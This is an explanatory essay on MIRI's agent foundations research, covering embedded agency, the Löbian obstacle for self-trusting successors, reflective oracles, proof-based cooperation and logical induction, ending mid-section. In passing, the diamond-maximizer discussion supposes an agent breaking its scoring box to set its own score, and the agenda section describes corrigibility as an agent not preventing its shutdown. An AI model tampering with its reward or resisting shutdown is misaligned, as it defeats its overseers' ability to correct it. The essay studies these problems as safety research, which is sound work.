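# MIRI's agent foundations research, 2013–2024, and why it stalled

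## What the agenda set out to do, and three explanations for its stall

Agent foundations is research on the basic theory of how an agent, meaning any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, should reason, decide and reflect on itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, pursued it from about 2013 to 2024. MIRI's researchers expected that machines would eventually exceed people at general reasoning. They thought making such machines safe would require a theory that did not yet exist, so they tried to develop one. They proved a number of theorems, and in 2016 they found a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, which remains their best-known result. Most of the problems they began with were still open when MIRI let the team go in 2024.

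The Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, and its publications turned toward proofs that year. In July, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that one attractive way of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences has no computable approximation. The same year, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote about programs that have to trust their own successors. MIRI published its reasons for this kind of work slightly later. Nate Soares, who became executive director in June 2015, set them out at length that July in *MIRI's Approach*, posted on the forum LessWrong (So8res 2015). Because there were no smarter-than-human machines to experiment on, he wrote, MIRI would specialize almost entirely in technical research and choose people for their mathematics and computer science. He granted that getting the world to build the right system was also a problem, but left it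 to others. MIRI's research team had three people at the time.

### The agent outside its world

What the researchers thought was missing is easiest to see against the best theory of an agent that already existed. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealized agent that takes turns with its environment. AIXI sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is just a number. AIXI does not know what the environment is, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees. It throws out the programs that conflict with the history so far and gives each survivor a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Then it looks ahead to some final turn *m* and takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward. Demski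 and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the choice at turn *k* as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. A universal computer *U* runs each program *q* on the agent's actions. The last sum keeps only the programs that reproduce the observations *o* and rewards *r*, and gives each a weight that depends on its length ℓ(*q*). The square bracket adds up the rewards. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent choosing its best action at each turn and averaging over the environment's possible responses.

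Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, call an agent that is separate from its environment "dualistic". They compare it to a man named Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent. She is part of the world she is reasoning about and trying to change, and she is smaller than it.

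Any program running on a real computer is in Emmy's position, where AIXI's guarantees break down. AIXI learns well if the true environment is on its list of hypotheses, but an agent smaller than the world cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it. AIXI is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out exactly, while every hypothesis on its list is computable, so the list includes no world that contains AIXI. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the best input, but Emmy's decision is itself a fact about her world, and she will make only one, so it is unclear what it means to compare it with her other options. Finally, a physical machine's memory is part of its environment, so the machine or someone else can alter it, and AIXI's formula cannot represent an event that changes the formula.

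Hutter accepts the diagnosis. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most obvious repair, which is to let the same weighted mixture of programs predict the agent's own actions along with everything else. They consider a very simple environment that sends back whatever bit the agent has just sent. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability the repaired model gives to the whole run of correct replies shrinks toward zero, whereas the probability AIXI's own mixture gives never falls below a fixed positive bound. The proof picks the actions adversarially, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence by itself. They also show that rescaling the probabilities to sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments.

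MIRI's researchers had a more thorough repair by 2015. They gave the agent, and every program on its list, access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same device. The agent then belongs to the class of things it can reason about. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but they see a serious limit. The agent still has unbounded computing power, so it is not clear how it would treat improvements to itself. The approach therefore leaves out much of what makes Emmy's situation hard. Researchers are still working on the problem, sometimes for reasons unrelated to MIRI's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, is motivated by learning among many agents. In it, a single model of the universe generates both the agent's actions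 and its perceptions, and the agent estimates an action's effect by conditioning on having taken it.

### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released its plan for the missing theory on 23 December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers, one for each problem area. The plan was first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In July 2016 MIRI gave it the title that agent foundations is named after, to distinguish it from a new agenda on machine learning. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the machine learning agenda was to take about half of the research team's time from then on.

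The report, by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, begins from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying good goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers fix the mistakes they will inevitably have made. Most of the questions that looked approachable fell under reliability. Soares and Fallenstein grouped four topics there under the heading of highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which amounts to a search for complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making:

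- Realistic world-models: how can an agent learn about a world that contains it, and pursue goals that concern things in that world and not merely its own observations?
- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available to a fixed program that will, in fact, take only one action?
- Logical uncertainty: what probabilities should a reasoner give to facts that already follow from what it knows but that it has not had time to compute?
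- Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how can an agent reason reliably about a more capable agent whose actions it cannot predict?

Two more topics, corrigibility and value learning, covered the remaining challenges. A corrigible agent accepts correction or shutdown and does not work to prevent it. Value learning is the problem of getting a machine to infer from examples what its operators want, since nobody can write all of it down.

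Under these headings Soares and Fallenstein posed fourteen technical problems. Several require a definition, such as a formal statement of the learning problem faced by an agent inside its environment. On logical uncertainty, they admitted that it was not yet clear which properties a starting assignment of probabilities should have, or which it could have. Corrigibility had no formal statement, only toy cases such as an agent that should neither press its own off switch nor stop anyone else from pressing it.

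### Why MIRI started with theory

The case for starting here rests on the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillator on a circuit board. One of the resulting designs ignored the capacitors. It used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. If the search had run on a simulated board without radio reception, testing there could not have shown that such solutions were possible. MIRI concluded that the designers of a search more capable than themselves would need both test results and an understanding of why the search returns only acceptable solutions.

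To find out which understanding was missing, Soares asked what would remain unsolved even if the task were much easier, with a computer the size of Jupiter and the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. AIXI doesn't solve this problem, because its hypotheses are programs that output observations and rewards, and it never looks inside them for carbon atoms. With that much computing power, brute force would earn high scores from a box that gives out scores and can't be broken. If the box can be broken, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open it and set the score directly. An agent that wants actual diamond has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still be able to find them after it learns that atoms are made of smaller things. Nobody knew how to write that program for a computer of any size, and Soares took this as a sign that a concept was missing, not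 just processing speed.

He then kept only the problems that allowed mathematical work right away, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI system. He included the last condition because one can hardly trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable ones. Soares and Fallenstein added that the results should help with alignment in particular. They conceded that some readers found decision theory and logical uncertainty more like general AI theory, but replied that even an idealized answer would give designers something to check their practical shortcuts against.

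Much of the argument's force comes from history. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by building the tree of all possible continuations and working backward from the ends. No computer could run it, but practical chess programs approximated it, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion nearly half a century later. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation that proved useful once there were computers. Andrey Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, which would update every belief exactly by Bayes' rule, but the ideal lets a designer see, for instance, that a program can never learn something it initially gave a probability of zero.

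These are all successes, so they are a poor guide to how often such attempts fail. The chess comparison is also imperfect, because the rules of chess defined a win long before Shannon wrote, while nobody had defined the equivalent of checkmate for a corrigible agent. Kolmogorov's case seems closer to MIRI's, because people there had strong intuitions and persistent contradictions but no agreed formal basis. By Soares's own account, philosophers and mathematicians had been reasoning themselves into paradoxes about uncertainty for hundreds of years before anyone resolved them.

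MIRI's Soares and Fallenstein granted that applications have often preceded theory, and that systems made of poorly understood heuristics might reach superintelligence. But they claimed that people would be unlikely to succeed in aligning a system built that way. They also acknowledged, in the original version of their report, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), that their work might turn out not to matter. They answered that any work done in advance runs the same risk, and that starting early is wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute.

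### Three explanations

In 2020 MIRI wrote that a research program had "largely failed". It meant a mostly unpublished, engineering-heavy program begun in 2017, not agent foundations. MIRI kept its agent foundations team until 2024, when it let the team go for a different stated reason.

The agenda may have stalled because too few people worked on it. Research is labor-limited when a shortage of capable people or hours is the main thing holding it back, so that adding more would speed it up nearly in proportion. Soares described MIRI in roughly these terms in 2015. He wrote that three researchers could tackle only so many problems, but that the approach could "scale up dramatically" and there was no shortage of questions. If he was right, the record should contain well-posed problems that went untouched because no one was available to work on them. Output should have risen as MIRI hired and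 fallen as people left, and a competent newcomer should have been able to pick up an open question and answer it.

Research can also be insight-limited, meaning that it lacks a new idea or definition, which adding researchers does not reliably supply. In that case, results should come in clusters, each following a new idea, separated by long periods with few results that hiring does little to shorten. The open questions should be ones that nobody can state precisely. The fourteen problems of 2014 partly fit this description, but that is weak evidence because the opening list of any young field is vague. The evidence would be much stronger if the same questions still lacked definitions after capable people had worked on them full time for years.

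The remaining explanation is that MIRI chose the wrong problems, and that solving them would not have delivered what MIRI chose them for. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a version of this objection in 2017. This explanation predicts that even complete and correct results will go unused by people who build AI systems or try to make them safe. MIRI said its theories were meant to supply concepts, not algorithms to run, so the test is whether people working on real systems took up the concepts. Disuse soon after a result is weak evidence, since an incomplete theory may be useless for that reason alone.

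All three explanations can be true at once, and some would produce the same symptoms. Newcomers have nowhere to start on a problem that nobody can define, so a group that lacks ideas may also be unable to put new hires to work, which an outsider can mistake for a staff shortage. Ten people trying out definitions may find a good one sooner than three, so adding people may help produce ideas, though inefficiently and unpredictably. And a question may be hard to define because it is the wrong question. The explanations differ most on what a larger team would have achieved between 2014 and 2024. If labor was the limit, tripling the team would have brought close to three times the progress. If ideas were the limit, it would have improved the chance of finding the next one. If MIRI had picked the wrong problems, it would mostly have produced more theorems that nobody used.

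## Agents that must trust their successors

MIRI's first precise result on Vingean reflection identified an obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to describe an agent that builds a successor, or rewrites itself, and passes its goals on intact. They called this a "tiling" agent because each generation approves the construction of another much like it, so the pattern repeats like tiles. Yudkowsky wrote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that they refined the work at MIRI workshops in November 2012, with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano, and in April 2013.

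MIRI's researchers studied agents that act on proofs. They didn't expect real AI systems to look like theorem provers, but proof-based agents were the kind they knew how to prove things about.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system *T*, a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. *T* might be Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, plus a description of the agent's surroundings. The agent has a goal *G*, such as preventing a reactor meltdown, and takes an action only after proving in *T* that it leads to *G*. One action it could take is to build a successor that reasons in *T* and follows the same rule, but runs on a faster computer.

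The parent can't check the successor's actions one at a time. The successor will meet situations that the parent has never considered, and if the parent could work out every response in advance there would be little reason to build it. So the parent has to argue in general terms. Let *b* be any action the successor might take, and let *X* be the sentence "if the successor does *b*, then *G*". The argument runs:

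1. The successor does *b* only if it has found a proof of *X* in *T*. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So if the successor does *b*, then *T* proves *X*.
3. If *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true.
4. So if the successor does *b*, then *G*.

The third step looks the most innocent. Anyone who uses PA believes that its theorems are true. But the parent acts only on proofs in *T*, so it must prove the third step in *T* as well, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out in almost every case. Write □*X* for the sentence "*T* proves *X*", and ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem is then

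$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box X\to X),\ \text{ then } T\vdash X.$$

So *T* can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X*" only when it can already prove *X*. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If *X* is a contradiction, then "if *X* is provable, then *X*" means that *T* is consistent, so if *T* proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

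The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence *S* that is equivalent, in *T*, to "if *T* proves *S*, then *X*". Assume that *T* proves □*X* → *X*, and reason inside *T*. Suppose that *T* proves *S*. Then *T* also proves that it proves *S*, since checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. By the definition of *S*, *T* also proves that if it proves *S*, then *X*. So *T* proves *X*, and by the assumption *X* holds. This shows, in *T*, that if *T* proves *S*, then *X*. That statement is equivalent to *S*, so *T* proves *S*. *T* then also proves that it proves *S*, and therefore proves *X*.

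The parent needed the third step for every action *b*. If *T* supplied it, *T* would prove *X* for every *b*, including "if the successor drains the coolant, then the reactor never melts down". An agent using *T* would then approve any action. If *T* proves only truths, the third step is available only for actions the parent can already verify one by one, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

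### Successors that trust less

The simplest repair is to give the successor a weaker system. *T*₀ is PA, and *T*₁ adds to it, for every sentence *X*, the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *X*, then *X*". *T*₂ is built from *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the new axioms in each system cover only proofs in the system below it. An agent that reasons in *T*₅ can go through all four steps for a successor that reasons in *T*₄, which can do the same for one that reasons in *T*₃.

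This approach limits the number of generations. An agent that starts at *T*₁₀₀ and rewrites itself once a day has to stop after a hundred days, because an agent in *T*₀ can't approve any successor by this argument. Starting higher only delays this. Logicians can define a system that contains every finite level, but an agent using it must still choose a finite level for its first successor, and in general every descending sequence of levels is finite. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, even though it is meant to be the more capable reasoner.

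Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found techniques that keep the chain from running out, but by their own account these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, also from 2013, helps explain why it is hard to do better. It concerns an agent that has the full trust in its successors that Löb's theorem rules out.

Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody presses a certain button on some day, no matter which. A new copy of the agent takes over each morning. On day *n* the agent presses the button unless it can prove the sentence *L*ₙ, "somebody presses the button after day *n*". Now suppose that *T*, contrary to Löb's theorem, allowed the inference from "*T* proves *L*ₙ" to *L*ₙ without already proving *L*ₙ. On day *n* the agent can reason that tomorrow's copy will either press the button or find a proof of *L*ₙ₊₁. If the copy presses, *L*ₙ is true. If it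 finds a proof, then *L*ₙ₊₁ is true, so somebody presses the button later, and *L*ₙ is true in this case too. The agent has therefore proved *L*ₙ, so it doesn't press the button. The copies on all the other days reason in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and *T* has proved something false.

Agents in the descending hierarchy cannot put off pressing the button forever, because the last generation has no successor to leave it to. The limit on the number of generations, which had looked like a defect, ensures that the button gets pressed. A satisfactory theory would have to permit enough trust for an agent to build its equal, but not so much that every generation can leave the work to the next. Nobody at MIRI found a natural place to draw that line.

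### Truth in probabilities

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász tried a different route in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Löb's theorem is closely related to a result of Alfred Tarski's from the 1930s. Tarski showed that no consistent system containing arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, because the system could then express the liar's sentence, "this sentence is not true". The 2013 paper replaces truth with probability. A function *P* gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about *P*, and satisfies

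$$a<P(\varphi)<b\ \ \Longrightarrow\ \ P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

for all rational numbers *a* and *b*. The corner brackets stand for the code by which one sentence can mention another. In words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between two bounds, then *P* gives probability 1 to the statement that it does.

The liar's sentence now becomes "*P* gives this sentence a probability below ½". If *P* did give it less than ½, then by the principle above *P* would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what the sentence claims, so the sentence would have probability 1. If *P* gave it more than ½, *P* would assign probability 1 to the sentence being false, so the sentence would have probability 0. Its probability must therefore be exactly ½. *P* then assigns probability 1 to the value lying between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but only probability ½ to its being below ½. This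 avoids the contradiction because the principle makes *P* accurate about its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin.

"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" proved that such a *P* exists. The proof used a fixed-point theorem, which doesn't give a way to find *P*. No program could compute one, because *P* must give probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, and no program can separate these two groups. The construction also didn't settle how an agent should reason about its successors. In a 2014 working paper, MIRI's Benya Fallenstein showed that a form of the procrastination paradox still arises in this logic.

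### Reflective oracles

Leaving a little uncertainty right at the boundary worked better in the theory of computation. No program can correctly predict every program that can consult it, because one of those programs could ask for a prediction of itself and then do the opposite. The reflective oracles mentioned earlier, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, solve this problem.

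Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define the oracle in a general form. A query consists of a program, an input for it, a possible output, and a number *p*. The program may flip coins and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the program produces that output with probability greater than *p*, and no if the probability is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. If the program might run forever without producing an output, the oracle's answers must be consistent with some way of dividing the missing probability among the possible outputs.

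The contrary program asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be *A*, then outputs *B* if the answer is yes and *A* if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the program outputs each letter half the time. Its probability of outputting *A* is then exactly ½, which is the only case where the definition allows a coin flip.

The original proof that reflective oracles exist was again a fixed-point argument with no construction, and it left unclear how far beyond ordinary computation they were. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gave a surprisingly low upper bound by showing that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can keep revising its estimate of each answer and the estimates will converge on the right one, though nobody can tell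 at any point how close the current estimate is. They also showed that no reflective oracle is computable, and that a reflective oracle can't be used to decide which programs halt. If a program could use their limit-computable oracle to decide which programs halt, it could also work out the oracle's answer to a question about the program itself and then contradict it.

The "grain of truth" in the title is a condition from game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict one another in a repeated game if each starts by giving some probability to what the others actually do. The condition fails if one player's best strategy is always more complicated than anything the other has considered, so the class of strategies the players consider must also contain the best responses to beliefs about that class. Large classes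 with this property are hard to find, but the strategies that can consult a shared reflective oracle form one, and it includes every computable strategy.

"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" (2016) proved that players using Thompson sampling converge on approximate equilibrium even when they don't know what game they are playing. In Thompson sampling, a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. According to Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, but their 2025 paper does. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability, although nothing in their decision rule tells them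 to randomize.

Reflective oracles are probably the most complete piece of mathematics to come out of MIRI's work on reflection, but they leave out the difficulty that gave Vingean reflection its name, which is that an agent can't fully predict a successor smarter than itself. An agent with the oracle can find another agent's probabilities as precisely as it likes by asking about one value of *p* after another and halving the interval each time, so it never meets a successor it can't predict. Reflective oracles explain how equally capable agents can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but not how an agent can trust a more capable one.

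Others have used the machinery for their own purposes. Wyeth and colleagues apply it to an agent that chooses its next action by predicting its own later behavior, whereas AIXI plans that behavior. They compare this to reinforcement learning systems that train a model on the results of a computationally intensive search so that they can search less. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a "reflective universal inductor oracle", which it proves exists, to obtain a universal predictor whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents that use the same predictor.

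### Cooperation by proof

Meanwhile, MIRI's researchers had found a use for Löb's theorem itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so an extra space in the code of one of two CliqueBots makes both defect.

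In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky studied FairBot, a program that searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself, each program's cooperation seems to depend on first proving that the other will cooperate, which suggests that neither will find a proof.

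Two copies of FairBot do cooperate, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short proof. Let *C* be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If PA proves *C*, then FairBot's search succeeds and it cooperates, so *C* is true. This follows from FairBot's code, and PA can verify it. So PA proves □*C* → *C*.
2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *C*.
3. So a proof of *C* exists. FairBot finds it and cooperates.

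The parent agent's argument failed because it needed □*X* → *X* to hold for every action, which nothing guarantees. FairBot needs the implication for only one sentence, and its code makes the implication true there. As long as PA proves only true statements about what programs do, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though defecting would earn more at no risk. The 2014 paper therefore includes PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system than PA, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

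None of these programs could run, because a search through all possible proofs never ends when there is nothing to find. Andrew Critch dealt with this by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019, though according to MIRI he first wrote it up while working there. If FairBot searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols and defects when it finds none, two copies still cooperate once *k* is large enough. Roughly, this works because writing the number *k* takes only about log *k* symbols, so a proof about a program with a huge search limit can be far shorter than the limit.

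Critch and colleagues later called the bounded program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explained why two DupocBots also form a Nash equilibrium. Both players earn the reward for mutual cooperation, and because DupocBot can't be exploited, neither can earn more by switching to a different program. They also specified a concrete proof system and checked their results in Lean 4, which verifies proofs mechanically. They settled an open question by proving what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

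How large *k* must be is still unknown. Levine poses this as an open problem for mathematicians new to the field: given a proof of □*X* → *X* that is *k* symbols long, how many symbols might the shortest proof of *X* require? A programmer could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to decide how much searching to allow. Duclaux and colleagues state some of their results conditionally because those results also depend on an unanswered question about proof length. In a rival method, a program runs its opponent's code and responds to what it sees, but occasionally acts without running it so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Its proponents consider it more robust than the Löbian approach.

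More researchers could probably answer more of this branch's questions, since the questions are stated exactly and a group at ETH Zürich that had no part in the original work was able to answer one. But the questions are about two programs reading each other's code, and answering all of them would still not tell an agent when to trust a successor too complicated for it to predict.

### Where the line stopped

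In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs should decide whether to modify itself, and the question still lacks a satisfactory definition. After about 2016, the people working on agent foundations at MIRI changed almost completely, and their focus moved from reflection to embeddedness. The logical inductors of 2016 have a form of trust in their own future beliefs, but those beliefs are about mathematics, not decisions. John Wentworth, an independent researcher with similar aims, thinks reflection was the wrong place to start.

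Abram Demski returned to the problem after MIRI let the team go. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that probabilistic agents tile. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance. The two agents can be the same machine at different times, or a person and an AI system.

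Demski and colleagues then consider agents that follow updateless decision theory, which roughly means doing now what one would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, including a response to every observation it might ever make. A short proof shows that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behavior without it, so the two are equally good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

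A second, more realistic version chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between, and it gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and gets $5 instead of $10. To prove that such an agent does not modify itself, Demski and colleagues had to assume that it never faces this kind of problem. They write that its trust in itself then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", namely that it believes its own decisions are good.

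They then try narrower assumptions, such as letting each self-modification change only one future response, and they describe all their results as mathematical sketches. More than a decade after the Löbian obstacle, theorists still largely had to assume the agent's trust in its later self. The obstacle was no longer the reason, since these agents don't need to prove anything. Theorists lacked an account of what the agent could know about a later self, short of predicting its choices, that would justify trusting it. This fits a problem limited by insight better than one limited by labor, though only a handful of people have ever worked on it.

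## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

A computer can learn a great deal without new input by working out the consequences of what it already knows. An agent that reasons about its own later self, or about any program too slow to run, therefore needs probabilities for facts it could in principle calculate but hasn't. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty.

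Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π should presumably assign a probability of about 10% to the claim φ that it is a 7. But the rules of probability require that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*, if φ is true then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The rules therefore allow only a probability of 0 or 1, and the reasoner must already know the digit to pick the right one. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950.

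The usual argument for the rules of probability has the same flaw. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out, and Bruno de Finetti showed that people whose probabilities break the rules will accept one. But by his definition, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the customer doesn't, such as a digit of π, so only someone who knew every consequence of their beliefs would be safe.

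### Earlier attempts

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule so that *B* must be at least as probable as *A* only once the reasoner has proved that *A* implies *B*. Paul Christiano made a similar proposal in 2014. The relaxed rule permits a probability of 10% for the digit of π, but it also permits 99%, because it does not specify what the probability should be before there is a proof.

Other researchers asked instead what a reasoner with unlimited time would believe. In 1964, Haim Gaifman gave an answer that amounts to a weighting over complete theories, which are the consistent ways of settling every sentence as true or false. Theorems get probability 1 and contradictions get 0. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and others described a weighting of this kind with two attractive features. It never gives probability 0 or 1 to a sentence that the axioms leave open, and its probability for a statement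 about all numbers approaches 1 as every instance is confirmed in turn. Sawin and Demski proved that no program can approximate any weighting with both features.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had encountered a related tension decades earlier. He wanted an inductive logic whose language could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities were in some sense accessible to whoever used them. Philosophers are still working out how far these two demands conflict. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) makes "accessible" precise by measuring how complex the definition of the probabilities has to be.

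Demski's own 2012 proposal gave up certainty about universal statements. Roughly, it picks sentences at random, favoring short ones, and keeps each sentence that doesn't contradict those already kept. A program can approximate the resulting probabilities, and the longer it runs, the closer its estimates get to a coherent set of beliefs.

Coherence in the limit doesn't constrain what a reasoner believes at any particular time. Until it finishes running a slow program on the input 7, a reasoner could be 100% sure that the output is 0 and also 100% sure that it is 1, and still be coherent in the limit. A reasoner can even easily end up with probability 1 on exactly the provable sentences, by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing that to 1 whenever a search finds a proof. Nobody had a method that made good guesses before the proofs were found.

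### Trading in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the Dutch book but limited the bookmaker's computing power. They imagine a process that slowly publishes theorems. For example, by day *n* it might have published everything that PA can prove in at most *n* characters. Each day, a market lists a price for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents represents a probability of 40%.

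A trader is a program that places orders. On day *n* it must finish its calculations in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. Its orders can depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't flip a large purchase into a large sale. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's orders, including a bet against Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

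| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | buy 4 shares | −$3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | sell 3 shares | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | sell 1 share | +$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47 in all. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every "world", meaning every way of labeling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Before the source publishes 1 + 1 = 2, that sentence is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true in some worlds. In those worlds the four shares are worthless and the trader owes $3 and $1 on what it sold, so it is down $6.47. After the source publishes the theorem, the four shares are worth $4 in every remaining world and the trader owes at most $1, so it has made $0.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

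Suppose that these prices never change, the trader places the same orders every day, and the source publishes 1 + 1 = 2 on day 10. The trader is never down more than $58.23, its loss on day 9 in the least favorable world. From day 10 onward, every order it has placed has gained at least 53 cents, so by day *n* its profit is at least 0.53*n* dollars, which grows without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. Write $T_i(\overline{\mathbb P})$ for the orders on day *i* at the market's prices, $D_n$ for the theorems published by day *n*, and $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ for the worlds that agree with them. A trader exploits the market if the set

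$$\Big\{\,\mathbb W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb P})\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ \mathbb W\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\Big\}$$

of its possible net worths has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits is a logical inductor.

Shares are valued by what they are worth in each remaining world, not paid out only when the source publishes a proof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that paying out only on proof would make the market a bet on provability, so its prices would not be useful for sentences that have no proof either way. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. When the source publishes "φ or ψ", at least one set of ten shares is worth $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead although neither sentence will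 ever have a proof.

### How to compute the prices

A market can defend itself against any single trader by choosing the day's prices with that trader's orders in view. Let $T(V)[\varphi]$ be the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at prices *V*, with a negative number for a sale, and adjust every price by the rule

$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\varphi)=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi)+T(V)[\varphi])\big).$$

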